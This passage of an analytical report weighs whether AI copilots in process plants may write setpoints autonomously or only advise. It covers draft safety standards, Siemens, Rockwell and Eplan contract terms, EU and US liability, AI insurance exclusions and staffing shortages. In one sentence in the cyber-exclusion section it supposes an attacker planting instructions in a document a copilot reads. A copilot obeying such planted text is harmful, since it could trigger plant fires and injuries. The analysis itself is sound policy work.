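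A draft of the new edition from BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into classes, following TR 5469. Engineers can develop and review class I software with existing safety standards. Existing standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. They cannot yet do so for class III. The draft covers class I directly and class II only together with the requirements of TS 22440, so the new edition partly depends on an unfinished document.

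A general-purpose language model would probably belong to class III if it made safety decisions itself, because there is no agreed set of methods for showing that its decisions are reliable enough. If engineers instead use one to write a conventional program, they can review and test the program with the methods they already use. A draft of the software part, also from BSI, contains requirements for design, testing and other support tools, which would seem to cover a drafting copilot.

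None of this will change IEC 61511 automatically. Its current edition implements the 2010 version of IEC 61508, so the new provisions will probably affect suppliers that design safety equipment under IEC 61508 before they affect plants. Until IEC revises IEC 61511, an operating company that wants a copilot to work on its safety system has to apply clauses that IEC wrote for human engineers and conventional software tools.

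## Vendor disclaimers and legal liability

IEC 61511 affects who may authorise a change to a plant. If the change causes damage, contracts and liability law determine who pays. Vendors' contracts for AI services commonly require the customer to check the output before relying on it, but a copilot that writes changes autonomously acts before anyone has checked them. A vendor could therefore argue that the customer can meet this requirement only if the copilot stays advisory.

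### Siemens' terms for AI services

Siemens has a short set of standard terms for AI services that supplements its longer main agreement with each customer. Version 1.2, *Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use*, dates from September 2025. Version 1.3, *Artificial Intelligence Terms*, followed in August 2026 and is much shorter.

| Subject | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk use | Siemens does not intend the services for high-risk applications under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, and the customer must notify Siemens of any such plan | No clause |
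| Checking output | The customer is solely responsible for checking accuracy and completeness before using, sharing or relying on output | The customer is responsible for reviewing accuracy, completeness, suitability and possible infringement before using, disclosing or relying on output |
| Warranty | None on accuracy, reliability, suitability or availability | No clause |
| Liability for inaccurate output | None, as far as the law allows | No clause |
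| Claims that output infringes someone's rights | Siemens does not cover them | Siemens does not cover them, as far as the law allows |

The customer still has a duty to review, but the wording no longer includes "solely" and now includes "suitability", which would cover a setpoint that is permitted but wrong for a heater with a blocked tube.

The lack of warranty and liability clauses in Version 1.3 probably changes little, because the main agreement has its own and Version 1.3 overrides it only where the two conflict. In Siemens' *Universal Customer Agreement* (2024), the company promises that a cloud service will perform substantially as its documentation describes and disclaims every other warranty, including any that the service is fail-safe or free of errors. The agreement limits Siemens' total liability for a subscription to the fees of the previous 12 months and excludes liability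 for lost production, except where the law forbids such limits. A newer text, Siemens' *Universal Customer Agreement (UCA)* (2026), has applied since 13 April 2026 and may differ in detail.

Why Siemens removed the high-risk clause is less clear. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer that uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose its provider did not intend takes over the provider's legal duties for that use. The old clause helped to establish what Siemens intended. Without it, the intended use depends on the product's instructions and marketing. The change log of Siemens' software division (*Mis muutus?* in the Estonian edition) has no entry on version 1.3, so the reason for the change is unknown. In November 2026 Siemens' British website still had version 1.2, with two clauses from version 1.3 at the end, so a customer there would need to check which text its order refers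 to.

#### Plant automation products

Both versions come from the software division, which also sells design software unrelated to running plants. But the division's change log lists terms for automation software and process automation, and it mentions the Industrial Engineering Copilot. Siemens' *Documentation and Supplemental Terms for TIA Portal Cloud* (2024) places the online version of its PLC programming software under a Universal Customer Agreement, the kind of contract that the AI terms amend. The AI terms can therefore cover plant automation, but only if the order includes them. In the *Customer Agreements* of Brightly, a Siemens subsidiary that sells maintenance software, AI features may likewise fall under the Siemens AI terms if the order form refers to them. None of these documents mentions Eigen.

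Siemens also uses "high risk" in an engineering sense that is separate from the AI Act. The terms for one of its building services define a High Risk System as one that needs features such as fail-safe design because its failure could foreseeably lead directly to death, injury or catastrophic property damage. The TIA Portal Cloud terms require machine builders who pass the service on to their customers to state that it is not designed for running a High Risk System that depends on it. A fired heater would meet the definition, but a heater with a separate trip does not depend on a copilot to stay safe. The wording might therefore allow a copilot that only moves the setpoint, but it would not allow one that selects the trip value.

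### Rockwell's and Eplan's terms

Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of PLCs, had no general clause on AI in the 2024 version of its standard software contract, the *Software and Cloud Services Agreement*. The 2026 version makes the customer solely responsible for checking AI output before using it, and under it the output never replaces work that "a duly trained and qualified individual" should do. It defines AI output to include an "action", so the company's lawyers have already considered AI that acts. Checking an action before using it amounts to approving it, so the clause, read literally, allows writes that the customer has approved but not autonomous ones.

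Rockwell also excludes "high risk activities", meaning uses in hazardous environments that need fail-safe performance and where a software failure could cause death, injury or severe damage. A customer can get an exception by consulting Rockwell about the particular installation and getting its written consent. This clause covers all the software in the agreement and was already in the 2024 version, so distrust of language models can't explain it.

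Another clause in both Rockwell versions bars customers from using the software's automation interface, or its other programmatic interfaces, with third-party software that Rockwell has not authorised in writing. An operating company would therefore need permission before using another firm's copilot to edit Rockwell projects through such an interface, even if the copilot only produced drafts.

Eplan, a German maker of electrical design software, issued terms for its copilot in May 2026. The copilot answers questions in text and has no role in running a plant. The terms nevertheless forbid high-risk use, make users solely responsible for how they use the answers, and require them to cover third-party claims against Eplan over that use. Eplan also warns that a convincing answer can be wrong and that two users who ask the same question may get different answers.

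Eplan's terms exclude less liability than the American contract does. Eplan has unlimited liability for intent and gross negligence, for negligent injury to life, body or health, and for claims under Germany's Product Liability Act. German law largely prevents a company from excluding these liabilities in its standard terms.

### What a duty to review implies

A contractual duty to review a copilot's output assumes that a person will check it before it takes effect. If the copilot writes to the control system autonomously, nobody does the review the contract relies on. A defender of the advisory-only rule might conclude that the contract then no longer allocates the risk properly and that the vendor could end up paying.

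The premises are sound, but the conclusion does not follow. If the contract required the customer to review the output and the customer arranged for nobody to do so, the customer has broken the contract. The vendor can cite the missing review as a further reason not to pay. The customer still bears the risk and has given up one means of controlling it.

The customer's best reply would be that the vendor sold a copilot to act without review and can't also insist on review. A court might well agree, especially if the documentation described autonomous writes as normal use, since Siemens' 2024 agreement warrants that cloud services will substantially match their documentation. But a vendor that wanted to sell autonomous writes would first rewrite the clause requiring review. Rockwell has done something similar for its autonomous mobile robots, which carry loads around factories without anyone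 approving each movement. In the same 2026 agreement, the customer accepts all risk of damage from using the robots, including injury and death, and agrees to cover Rockwell's liabilities. Whether or not courts would enforce that clause, it shows a vendor can sell autonomous machines and still use the contract to put the risk on the buyer.

The duty to review is also so common that it is weak evidence of whether a copilot may write to a control system. The 2024 terms for TIA Portal Cloud, which cover conventional engineering software, make the customer solely responsible for acting on recommendations and state that the tools do not replace professional judgment. Siemens' *Generative AI Service Terms of Use* also require users to verify answers before acting on them, even though they cover a chat service on the company's website that cannot control plant equipment.

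Siemens states in its 2024 main agreement that "Siemens does not control Customer's processes" and uses this as a ground for refusing to cover claims that third parties bring against the customer. The statement is plainly true when a copilot only gives advice, but it would be at least doubtful if a copilot running in Siemens' own cloud wrote setpoints to a customer's heater. Siemens could delete the sentence, but its software would still have changed the heater's setpoints, and that would matter to people who never signed the contract.

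A contract binds only the parties to it, so an injured worker has not agreed to review the copilot's output or to accept a limit of 12 months' fees. The vendor can ask its customer to agree to reimburse whatever it has to pay the worker, but this protects the vendor only to the extent that the customer can pay.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union is about to make it easier for injured people to claim compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A copilot already on sale would probably come under the new rules if a later update substantially changed it.

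The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's computers or in the vendor's cloud. The recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, name AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it.

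Several other provisions matter for copilots:

- Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person.
- Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to that person does not shrink because somebody else, such as an operator, also contributed to the damage.
- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.
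- A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, which could include an operating company that builds its own copilot.

The directive does much less for the operating company, because only natural persons can claim under it. It also excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a refinery heater, and purely financial losses, such as lost production. To recover these losses, the company depends on its contract and on national law. The European Commission also proposed a directive on negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

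A vendor has one more possible defence if its copilot only gives advice. According to the recitals of the new directive, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book, for example. A vendor could argue that a recommended setpoint is also only information. The worker would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the recommendation, and software is a product. Courts have yet to settle how the directive treats this. If the copilot itself sends the setpoint to the controller, the vendor can hardly claim to have supplied only information.

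### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

Breaking the safety requirements of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, could help an injured person prove a defect, although the Act does not decide who pays for an accident. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This category could cover a copilot at a power station or water works, but it would not cover one for a refinery heater, because oil refining is not on the list.

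The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. On a broad reading, the second part covers any copilot that can overheat a furnace. A recital suggests a narrower reading for critical infrastructure, under which safety components are systems, such as water pressure monitors, that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. On that reading, a copilot that adjusts ordinary setpoints would not be a safety component, but one that decides when to trip a boiler would be.

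The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, including pressure equipment, and an outside body must assess the product. In the refinery, the tubes of a fired heater are usually pressure equipment, so a copilot that controlled their protection might qualify, whereas one that explained alarms would not.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not require those systems to be advisory-only. People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, override its output and stop it. The oversight needed depends on the risk and on how autonomous the system is, which implies that some high-risk systems will act autonomously. The article requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally verify a match before anyone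 acts on it. It has no such requirement for power stations.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. On that timetable, the AI Act can't explain why copilots are advisory-only in 2026, except insofar as vendors are preparing for it.

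The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and matters more for factories than for refinery heaters. It sets requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying degrees of autonomy. Such a system must not make a machine go beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and the software must record data on its safety-related decisions. An outside body must assess any safety function that relies on self-evolving machine learning. It is debatable whether a language model is "self-evolving" if its developer freezes it before delivery.

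An operating company can also become a manufacturer under this regulation. This happens if it modifies a machine, physically or digitally, in a way the original maker did not plan, and the change creates a hazard or raises a risk enough to require new protective measures. Connecting a copilot with write authority to an assembly robot might count as such a modification. The company would then have to take on the maker's duties for the parts of the machine that the change affects. Neither regulation forbids AI from controlling equipment, but both attach conditions that become stricter as the AI gets closer to a safety function.

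### Liability in the United States

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and whether software counts as a product is unsettled. American courts distinguish products from information, much as the EU directive does. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a guide to wild mushrooms was not a product, although readers had fallen seriously ill. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A copilot's recommended setpoint resembles the chart more than the book. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

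Courts generally enforce limits on liability between businesses. Rockwell's agreement, governed by Wisconsin law, caps the company's total liability at the previous 12 months' licence fees and excludes lost profits and business interruption. These limits apply to negligence claims as well as contract claims. Workers' compensation pays injured employees regardless of fault and usually prevents them from suing their employer. An injured worker therefore has a strong incentive to sue another company, and the copilot's vendor would be an obvious candidate.

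### A burst tube in the example heater

Suppose the copilot chooses a setpoint of 372 °C instead of 365 °C while one of the heater's tubes is partly blocked, and the copilot has no reading of that tube's metal temperature. The tube overheats and bursts, and the fire burns a nearby employee. The safety instrumented system does not trip the heater in time because the combined outlet temperature never reaches 390 °C. Repairs cost €3 million, and lost production costs another €5 million. The plant is in the European Union, and the vendor put the copilot on the market in 2027 for a subscription of €100,000 a year.

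With advice, the operator reads the recommendation and enters 372 °C. With an autonomous write, the copilot sends the value itself.

| Claim | After advice | After an autonomous write |
|---|---|---|
| Worker against vendor | Possible, but the vendor can argue that it supplied information for a person to check | Possible, and that argument is much weaker |
| Worker against operating company | Depends on national law; the dispute is likely to concern the operator's decision | Depends on national law; the dispute is likely to concern the company's decision to let the copilot write |
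| Operating company against vendor | Mostly limited by contract; the operator accepted the value | Mostly limited by contract; stronger if the vendor had promised safe autonomous operation |
| Vendor against operating company | Possible if the contract has a reimbursement clause | The same, and the missing review may help the vendor |

The worker's claim against the vendor changes most. Whether the copilot gave advice or changed the setpoint itself, the worker has to show that it was defective, and one bad setpoint does not prove that. The vendor could answer that nobody can expect a copilot to detect a blockage without a sensor. The worker could reply that the copilot should have refused to raise the temperature without that reading, or at least warned that the reading was missing. If the copilot only gave advice, the vendor can add that it presented the product as an aid for trained operators,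 which affects the level of safety people may expect. If the copilot changed the setpoint itself, no operator checked the command before it reached the heater, so the software had to be safe enough to act alone. A copilot that writes only after approval falls between the two, because a person makes the decision but the vendor's software sends the command.

If the court finds a defect, the operator's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes the worker. Keeping a person in the loop therefore doesn't make a vendor immune. It mainly helps the vendor argue that there was no defect, or that the defect did not cause the injury.

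Whether the worker can also claim against the operating company depends on the country. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays the worker and bars most claims against the employer unless the employer acted intentionally. In countries that allow negligence claims, the evidence would depend on whether the copilot gave advice or wrote the value itself. If it gave advice, lawyers would ask whether a careful operator would have entered 372 °C. If it wrote the value, they would ask why the company permitted that range without a tube sensor, who was watching, and whether anyone had reviewed the decision to give the copilot write authority. Some of the responsibility would then shift from the operator to the managers and engineers who approved the arrangement.

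The operating company would bear nearly all of its own losses whether the copilot only advised or acted on its own. A contract like Siemens' 2024 agreement excludes the €5 million in lost production and caps the vendor's liability for the rest at €100,000, about 3 percent of the repair bill and 1.25 percent of the total loss. To recover even that much, the company would have to show that the vendor had broken the contract or was otherwise at fault, and the vendor would answer that the company had a duty to review the setpoint. Liability therefore gives the vendor a stronger reason than the operating company to insist that the copilot only advise. The company should care mainly about which arrangement causes fewer accidents.

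The vendor may also try to pass the cost of compensating the worker on to the operating company. The *High Risk Use* clause in another Siemens contract makes the customer cover third-party claims that arise from using the product in a High Risk System. Siemens' main agreement from 2024 may have a similar effect, because it requires the customer to cover claims relating to "Customer Content", which it defines to include output that the customer generates with a cloud service. A setpoint from a cloud-based copilot could fit this definition. The EU directive protects only the worker's claim, so national contract law would decide whether the vendor can enforce such a clause. If it can, the operating company would pay for the heater, the lost production and the worker's injuries, and would turn to its insurer.

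## What insurers ask for and exclude

Another argument for keeping copilots advisory is that insurers expect it, though this is inferred from what insurers exclude, ask about and recommend. No public policy wording or underwriter's statement appears to require it, but some of the private recommendations that insurers send plants after site visits may restrict copilots.

### Which policies would respond to the burst tube

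In the burst-tube example, a copilot's setpoint of 372 °C leads to €3 million of repairs, €5 million of lost production and an injured employee. Several policies could cover parts of this accident.

| Policy | Who holds it | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Operating company | Fire damage to the heater and the equipment around it |
| Machinery breakdown | Operating company | The tube itself, if it failed suddenly |
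| Business interruption | Operating company | Income lost while the heater is out of service |
| General liability | Operating company, vendor | Injuries to outsiders and damage to their property, including harm from a vendor's product |
| Technology errors and omissions | Vendor | Customers' financial losses from faulty software |
| Cyber | Operating company | Data recovery and downtime after an attack or, under some policies, a software failure |

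Business interruption cover usually depends on the property policy. If that policy excludes the fire, the claim for lost production typically fails too, and the company loses €8 million instead of €3 million. The employee's injury would normally be covered by workers' compensation or employer's liability insurance, because general liability policies usually exclude injuries to a company's own staff.

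Cyber and technology policies commonly exclude injury and physical damage, so they would cover little of the loss from a refinery fire. They matter more if a bad write to the control system stops production without damaging anything. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may cover an interruption involving AI, depending on the policy.

### How insurers influence plant practice

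An insurer has no legal power over a control room, but it can make a decision there more expensive. If a policy excludes losses from an activity, the operating company must cover them itself, and its lenders may object to the activity.

Questions on an application form can have a similar effect. Suppose a company tells its insurer that a qualified operator checks every setpoint the copilot proposes, and a year later it lets the copilot change setpoints without that check. After a fire, the insurer could argue that it had priced a different risk and try to reduce or refuse payment. The company might keep the operator's check to avoid that dispute.

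Underwriters of professional liability insurance have begun to ask how firms deploy and control AI, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan. In *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to insurers at Lloyd's of London, Hopkins (2026) suggests asking applicants, "Who would be checking the output and what are their qualifications?" Hopkins assumes that somebody checks, which gives the inference some support. But Hopkins was proposing questions for discussion, and others, about client consent and licensing, suit a law firm better than a refinery. A company could also answer that fixed software limits check the output, and the insurer could accept that or charge more.

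Many insurers know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, surveyed its members in 2025 and published the results in *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026). Respondents found the questions hard to answer, partly because insurers collect little data on AI use when they write policies. Insurers that don't ask whether a plant has a copilot can hardly enforce limits on what the copilot is allowed to do.

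In its comments on professional services, the Lloyd's Market Association also wrote that AI's benefits "cannot be fully realised if the output must be constantly overseen" by people. This counts against the idea that insurers generally expect a person to check everything, although the remark was not about control rooms.

### Exclusions for generative AI and for all AI

Many US insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces them:

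- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, so it has little bearing on plants.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

All three define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses". The exclusions therefore depend on whether generative AI was involved, even if it did not act autonomously, and they make no exception for output a person has approved. If an operator enters 372 °C on a copilot's advice and the resulting fire injures a visitor, the insurer could invoke CG 40 47 just as it could after an autonomous write. The operating company could reply that the operator's decision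 caused the injury, but this may not succeed. As Crawford (2026) explains in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, courts read "arising out of" broadly and require only a causal connection.

CG 35 08 could affect companies whose products contain no AI. Suppose a machine builder uses a copilot to draft a control program, an engineer reviews it, and the machine injures someone three years later because of a reversed condition in that program. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though the machine runs an ordinary PLC program. The exclusion could therefore apply to drafts that an engineer has reviewed, as well as to a copilot's direct writes to the control system.

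It is too early to know how much these forms will matter. Rosanes (2026) counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expects insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly, but thinks some will charge for the risk instead of excluding it. She notes that no leading court case has yet settled how to interpret the exclusions.

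The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors, and the managers of benefit plans. It applies to claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It could apply if shareholders sued a refinery's directors, whether for giving the copilot write authority or over bad advice from the copilot. The exclusion would not affect the refinery's property policy.

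Hopkins presents a specimen exclusion in similar terms. It applies to all AI, which it defines to include systems that produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so an advisory-only copilot clearly falls within it. It also excludes claims over inadequate AI procedures or training. A company with this exclusion gets no insurance benefit from having an operator approve each write, although approval may still prevent an accident. Exclusions like these give companies a reason to avoid copilots or buy separate cover, but little reason to prefer an advisory-only copilot to one with write authority.

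### Cyber exclusions in property policies

An older group of exclusions matters more for damage to the heater itself. In 2019, Lloyd's decided that policies should be clear about whether they covered losses from computer failures and attacks. Its bulletin, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, applied this first, from 1 January 2020, to policies covering damage to the customer's own property. *London Market Cyber Exclusions*, a guide by the broker BMS, describes the standard clauses that followed. Two of them, LMA5400 and LMA5401, are on the association's current list for power generation and other property (*Cyber Clauses*, 2026).

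LMA5401, the *Property Cyber and Data Exclusion*, is the stricter clause. It excludes any "cyber loss", which includes loss from an error in using or operating a computer system. The Lloyd's Market Association treats AI as software and therefore as part of a computer system. The exclusion could therefore apply to loss from a copilot's bad setpoint, whether the copilot wrote it or an operator entered it. Read literally, the clause could even apply when an operator mistypes a setpoint without a copilot, since a DCS is also a computer system.

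LMA5400 has a similar exclusion but restores cover for physical damage from a fire or explosion resulting from such an error, unless a malicious act was involved. If an overheated tube burst and fed a fire, this clause could cover the fire damage but not the tube. If an attacker had planted instructions in a document the copilot read, the company might lose cover for the fire too.

Neither clause depends on generative output or autonomous action. They give an operating company good reason to check its property policy before connecting a copilot to the control system, but the check is also worthwhile if the copilot is advisory-only or the plant has no copilot.

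### FM's engineering standards

FM, a large insurer of industrial property, publishes engineering recommendations called data sheets, which its field engineers use when they advise customers. FM bases them on research, outside standards and nearly 200 years of loss experience. In 2020, it announced regular evaluations of customers' industrial control systems. The engineers look for ways to reduce equipment failures and lost production from computer malfunction, operator error or attack, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *FM Global to conduct regular cyber engineering evaluations of industrial control systems* (2020).

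The data sheet most relevant to write authority is FM's *Process Safety* (2017), revised in 2018, before language-model copilots existed. It recommends that competent supervisors or managers review and approve all system changes, including temporary ones. System changes include changes to alarms and control schemes, as well as significant changes in operating conditions that take the process outside its safe limits. For the example heater, this recommendation covers much the same changes as OSHA's management-of-change rule.

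FM also asks for a hazard review and management approval of each "force", a command that holds an output at a fixed value regardless of sensor readings. For example, if the heater's outlet thermometer failed, a copilot might propose forcing the fuel valve to stay 40 percent open until someone replaced the thermometer. This could keep production going, but the control loop would no longer respond if the heater got too hot.

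The data sheet is the strongest evidence that an insurer expects people to approve consequential writes. Its recommendations apply to any change, whether an engineer or a copilot proposes it. They conflict with letting a copilot change alarms or logic without any review, but they allow it to send a change that a manager has approved, and they do not rule out autonomous setpoint moves within reviewed limits.

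FM has already adjusted its advice as power stations have come to rely more on automation. FM's *Fuel Fired Thermal Electric Power Generation Facilities* (2017) explains that control and safety logic used to be a backup for the operators. FM considers the logic more critical now that a control room may have only one or two operators. It therefore recommends testing every safety system each year, and after any change to it, to confirm that it works.

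### Insurance for AI that fails

Some insurers cover AI risks that others exclude, including Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, which works with Lloyd's, according to the National Law Review. Performance insurance of this kind typically pays when a model falls short of an agreed standard, such as a minimum accuracy, whether its output is advice or an action. S&P Global reports that Testudo, another start-up, offers a policy for harm caused by a company's generative AI.

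The start-up Harbor plans to insure autonomous action specifically. It would monitor a company's AI agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026). At a plant, the blocking would resemble the software limits around Joo and Kim's agents, and the insurer would have a financial interest in making it work. Harbor has raised $10 million, so a fire like the one in the example could cost it most of that unless larger insurers shared the risk. It is also unclear whether any of these products would cover physical damage at a refinery.

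### Pricing a risk without a loss record

Current exclusions do not single out autonomous writes, but insurers could have good reason to treat them differently. Insurers set premiums by estimating losses, and there is no loss record for copilots that write to process plants. An underwriter may therefore refuse cover, limit it or charge a high premium, any of which could make write authority not worthwhile for the plant.

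Insurers base a premium on the expected yearly loss, which is the frequency of an accident multiplied by its cost. If a copilot's writes caused an €8 million fire once in 1,000 years, the expected loss would be €8,000 a year. If they caused one every 100 years, it would be €80,000, nearly as much as the copilot's €100,000 subscription. Early operating experience is too limited to show which rate is closer to the truth. After 20 heater-years without a fire, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is still 0.15 fires a year, or €1.2 million in expected losses. Lowering the limit on expected losses to €8,000 a year would take about 3,000 heater-years without a fire.

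Underwriters do not have to wait that long, because they can also use engineering evidence. They know roughly how often heater tubes burst without a copilot, and they can examine the trips and the limits on what the copilot may write. They can also start with a low maximum payment and a large deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays.

The Lloyd's Market Association reports a lack of claims data on AI in general, and this affects advisory-only copilots too. They differ from other AI in that an accident after bad advice resembles an ordinary operator error, which insurers have covered for decades. But past claims for operator error are a reliable guide only if the copilot does not change how often operators make mistakes.

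A better reason for insurers to prefer human approval may be that many plants could use the same model. Francis-Pike and colleagues expect insurers to consider the risk that one flaw in a widely used AI system leads to many claims at once. If an update made a copilot underestimate tube temperatures, a hundred refineries might receive the same bad setpoint in the same week. Only the automatic limits could block that setpoint if the copilot wrote it autonomously, but if operators had to approve it, some would probably notice the error and warn the others. A long record from earlier versions would not remove this risk.

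Supporters of write authority reply that earlier automation also began without a loss record, and insurers learned to cover it. FM's advice on power stations supports this, since FM now treats automatic logic as essential protection. Cyber insurance supports it only partly. Insurers developed separate cyber policies, but the LMA5401 exclusion remains available for property policies years after Lloyd's asked for clarity. Insurance for autonomous writes could develop the same way, with specialist policies paying for downtime while physical damage remains hard to insure.

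Underwriters already consider some autonomous machines insurable. In the Lloyd's Market Association survey, everyone who answered the questions on self-driving cars thought it likely that the AI was making the driving decisions. Most considered the existing risk management adequate, though 27 percent did not. The group was small, and cars produce far more accident data than refinery heaters, but the answers show that underwriters do not consider a machine uninsurable just because no human approves its decisions.

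Someone has to bear the losses that occur before a track record exists. A large oil company that already pays the first several million euros of any loss could allow autonomous setpoint moves on a few heaters and share the results with its insurer. A small plant that depends on its insurer for a €3 million repair has much less freedom to do this and would need the insurer's written agreement before giving a copilot write authority.

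## Staff shortages and response speed as reasons to allow writes

Honeywell (2026) made the staffing case for more autonomy in June, when it announced Experion Cognition, a control platform whose AI agents act "on behalf of the operator". Experienced operators are retiring, Honeywell argues, and agents that handle abnormal situations can help fill the gap and let newer operators run a plant with a veteran's knowledge. As an argument for write authority, this needs three premises:

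1. Plants can't find enough experienced staff.
2. A copilot can do part of the missing people's work.
3. A copilot with write authority can do much more of that work than an advisory-only one.

Fu and Gabriel's assistant traces turbine trips through thousands of pages of logic, which makes the second premise plausible, but the other two premises are less certain.

### How short of staff plants are

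The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of plant operators to fall by 2035 and the number of people who repair plant equipment to grow.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and wastewater operators | 131,000 | 123,500 | −5.7% |
| Refinery operators, petroleum pump operators and gaugers | 32,900 | 32,300 | −1.9% |
| Power plant operators | 29,800 | 28,300 | −5.1% |
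| Gas plant operators | 18,200 | 17,100 | −6.0% |
| Chemical plant and system operators | 16,700 | 15,900 | −5.2% |
| Control and valve installers and repairers | 50,400 | 52,600 | +4.3% |
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 446,900 | 526,600 | +17.8% |

The Bureau has no separate category for control engineers, who would review a copilot's control logic, so there is no comparable official figure for them.

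In *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 10,000 openings a year, all to replace operators who leave. That is about one job in 13, and each new operator needs long training at the plant. The falling number of jobs doesn't itself show a shortage, because plants may just need fewer people, and the Bureau gives automation as a reason water works might.

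Surveys show more directly that water utilities have trouble filling posts. Water News Network's *We Need To Attract, Develop and Sustain Skilled Water Professionals* (2026) reports that 21 percent of utility employees can retire within five years and that vacancy rates average 9 percent. WaterWorld's *Aging infrastructure remains top concern* (2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents to a survey by Black & Veatch, an engineering firm that works for utilities, called staffing shortages a significant barrier to operations.

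The ageing workforce, however, ranked ninth among the water industry's concerns in this year's American Water Works Association survey of more than 2,100 water professionals, down from third in 2023 (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The association still warns that utilities are losing knowledge because experienced operators retire without a succession plan. Respondents also blamed low pay. Water operators earn a median of $60,020 a year, while refinery operators and related workers earn $96,710, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data for Occupations Not Covered in Detail*. Some utilities could therefore fill posts by paying more, if they can raise the money.

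The claim that plants are short of staff is well supported for water works. For refineries and chemical plants, it relies more on vendors' statements, and Honeywell's announcement gives no figures for the shortage it describes.

### What a write saves

Suppose the example heater runs hot. An operator without a copilot needs 30 minutes to find the cause, 5 to choose a new setpoint and 1 to enter it. With a good advisory-only copilot, the operator spends 5 minutes checking the suggested cause instead of 30 finding it, and the total falls from 36 minutes to 11. A copilot that writes after approval saves most of the minute spent entering the setpoint. An autonomous copilot saves all 11 minutes, but a person would have spent 10 of them checking its work.

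These times are invented, but the proportions fit what vendors report. Emerson says the time it takes to find the right information is one of the greatest obstacles to reacting quickly in the control room. A copilot removes that obstacle by answering questions, which requires no write authority.

Autonomous writes save operators more time when the moves are small and frequent. An operator who makes 40 setpoint moves in a 12-hour shift, at two minutes each, would save 80 minutes. But conventional controllers and older kinds of AI already make moves like these in some plants, so a shortage of operators is not by itself a reason to use a language model for them.

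Much of the work that short-staffed plants need done also happens away from the screen. The Bureau lists inspecting equipment, collecting samples, and cleaning tanks and filter beds among water operators' duties. Mechanics have the biggest projected growth in the table, and their work cannot be done by changing setpoints.

The staffing argument is most persuasive where nobody is in the control room. A small water works may have one operator for all its systems, and if that person is asleep at home, nobody is there to act on an advisory-only copilot's suggestions. The copilot could phone the operator for approval, but acting on the reply from outside requires a connection into the plant, which CISA and its partner agencies advise companies to avoid where they can. An on-site copilot that could make a few reversible writes at night, such as slowing a pump, would avoid this connection, but so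 would ordinary control logic that slows the pump when a tank is nearly full.

Honeywell says that Experion Cognition, which is meant for large plants, makes "automated decisions" as well as recommendations, whereas an expert has to approve the Operations Assistant's advice. It also says that the platform ran live as a proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates. But Honeywell does not specify which settings the agents changed, how often they acted or whether a language model made the decisions, and it describes the efficiency gain only as potential. Borouge plans further demonstrations before deciding how widely to use the platform.

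### Thin staffing weakens the human check

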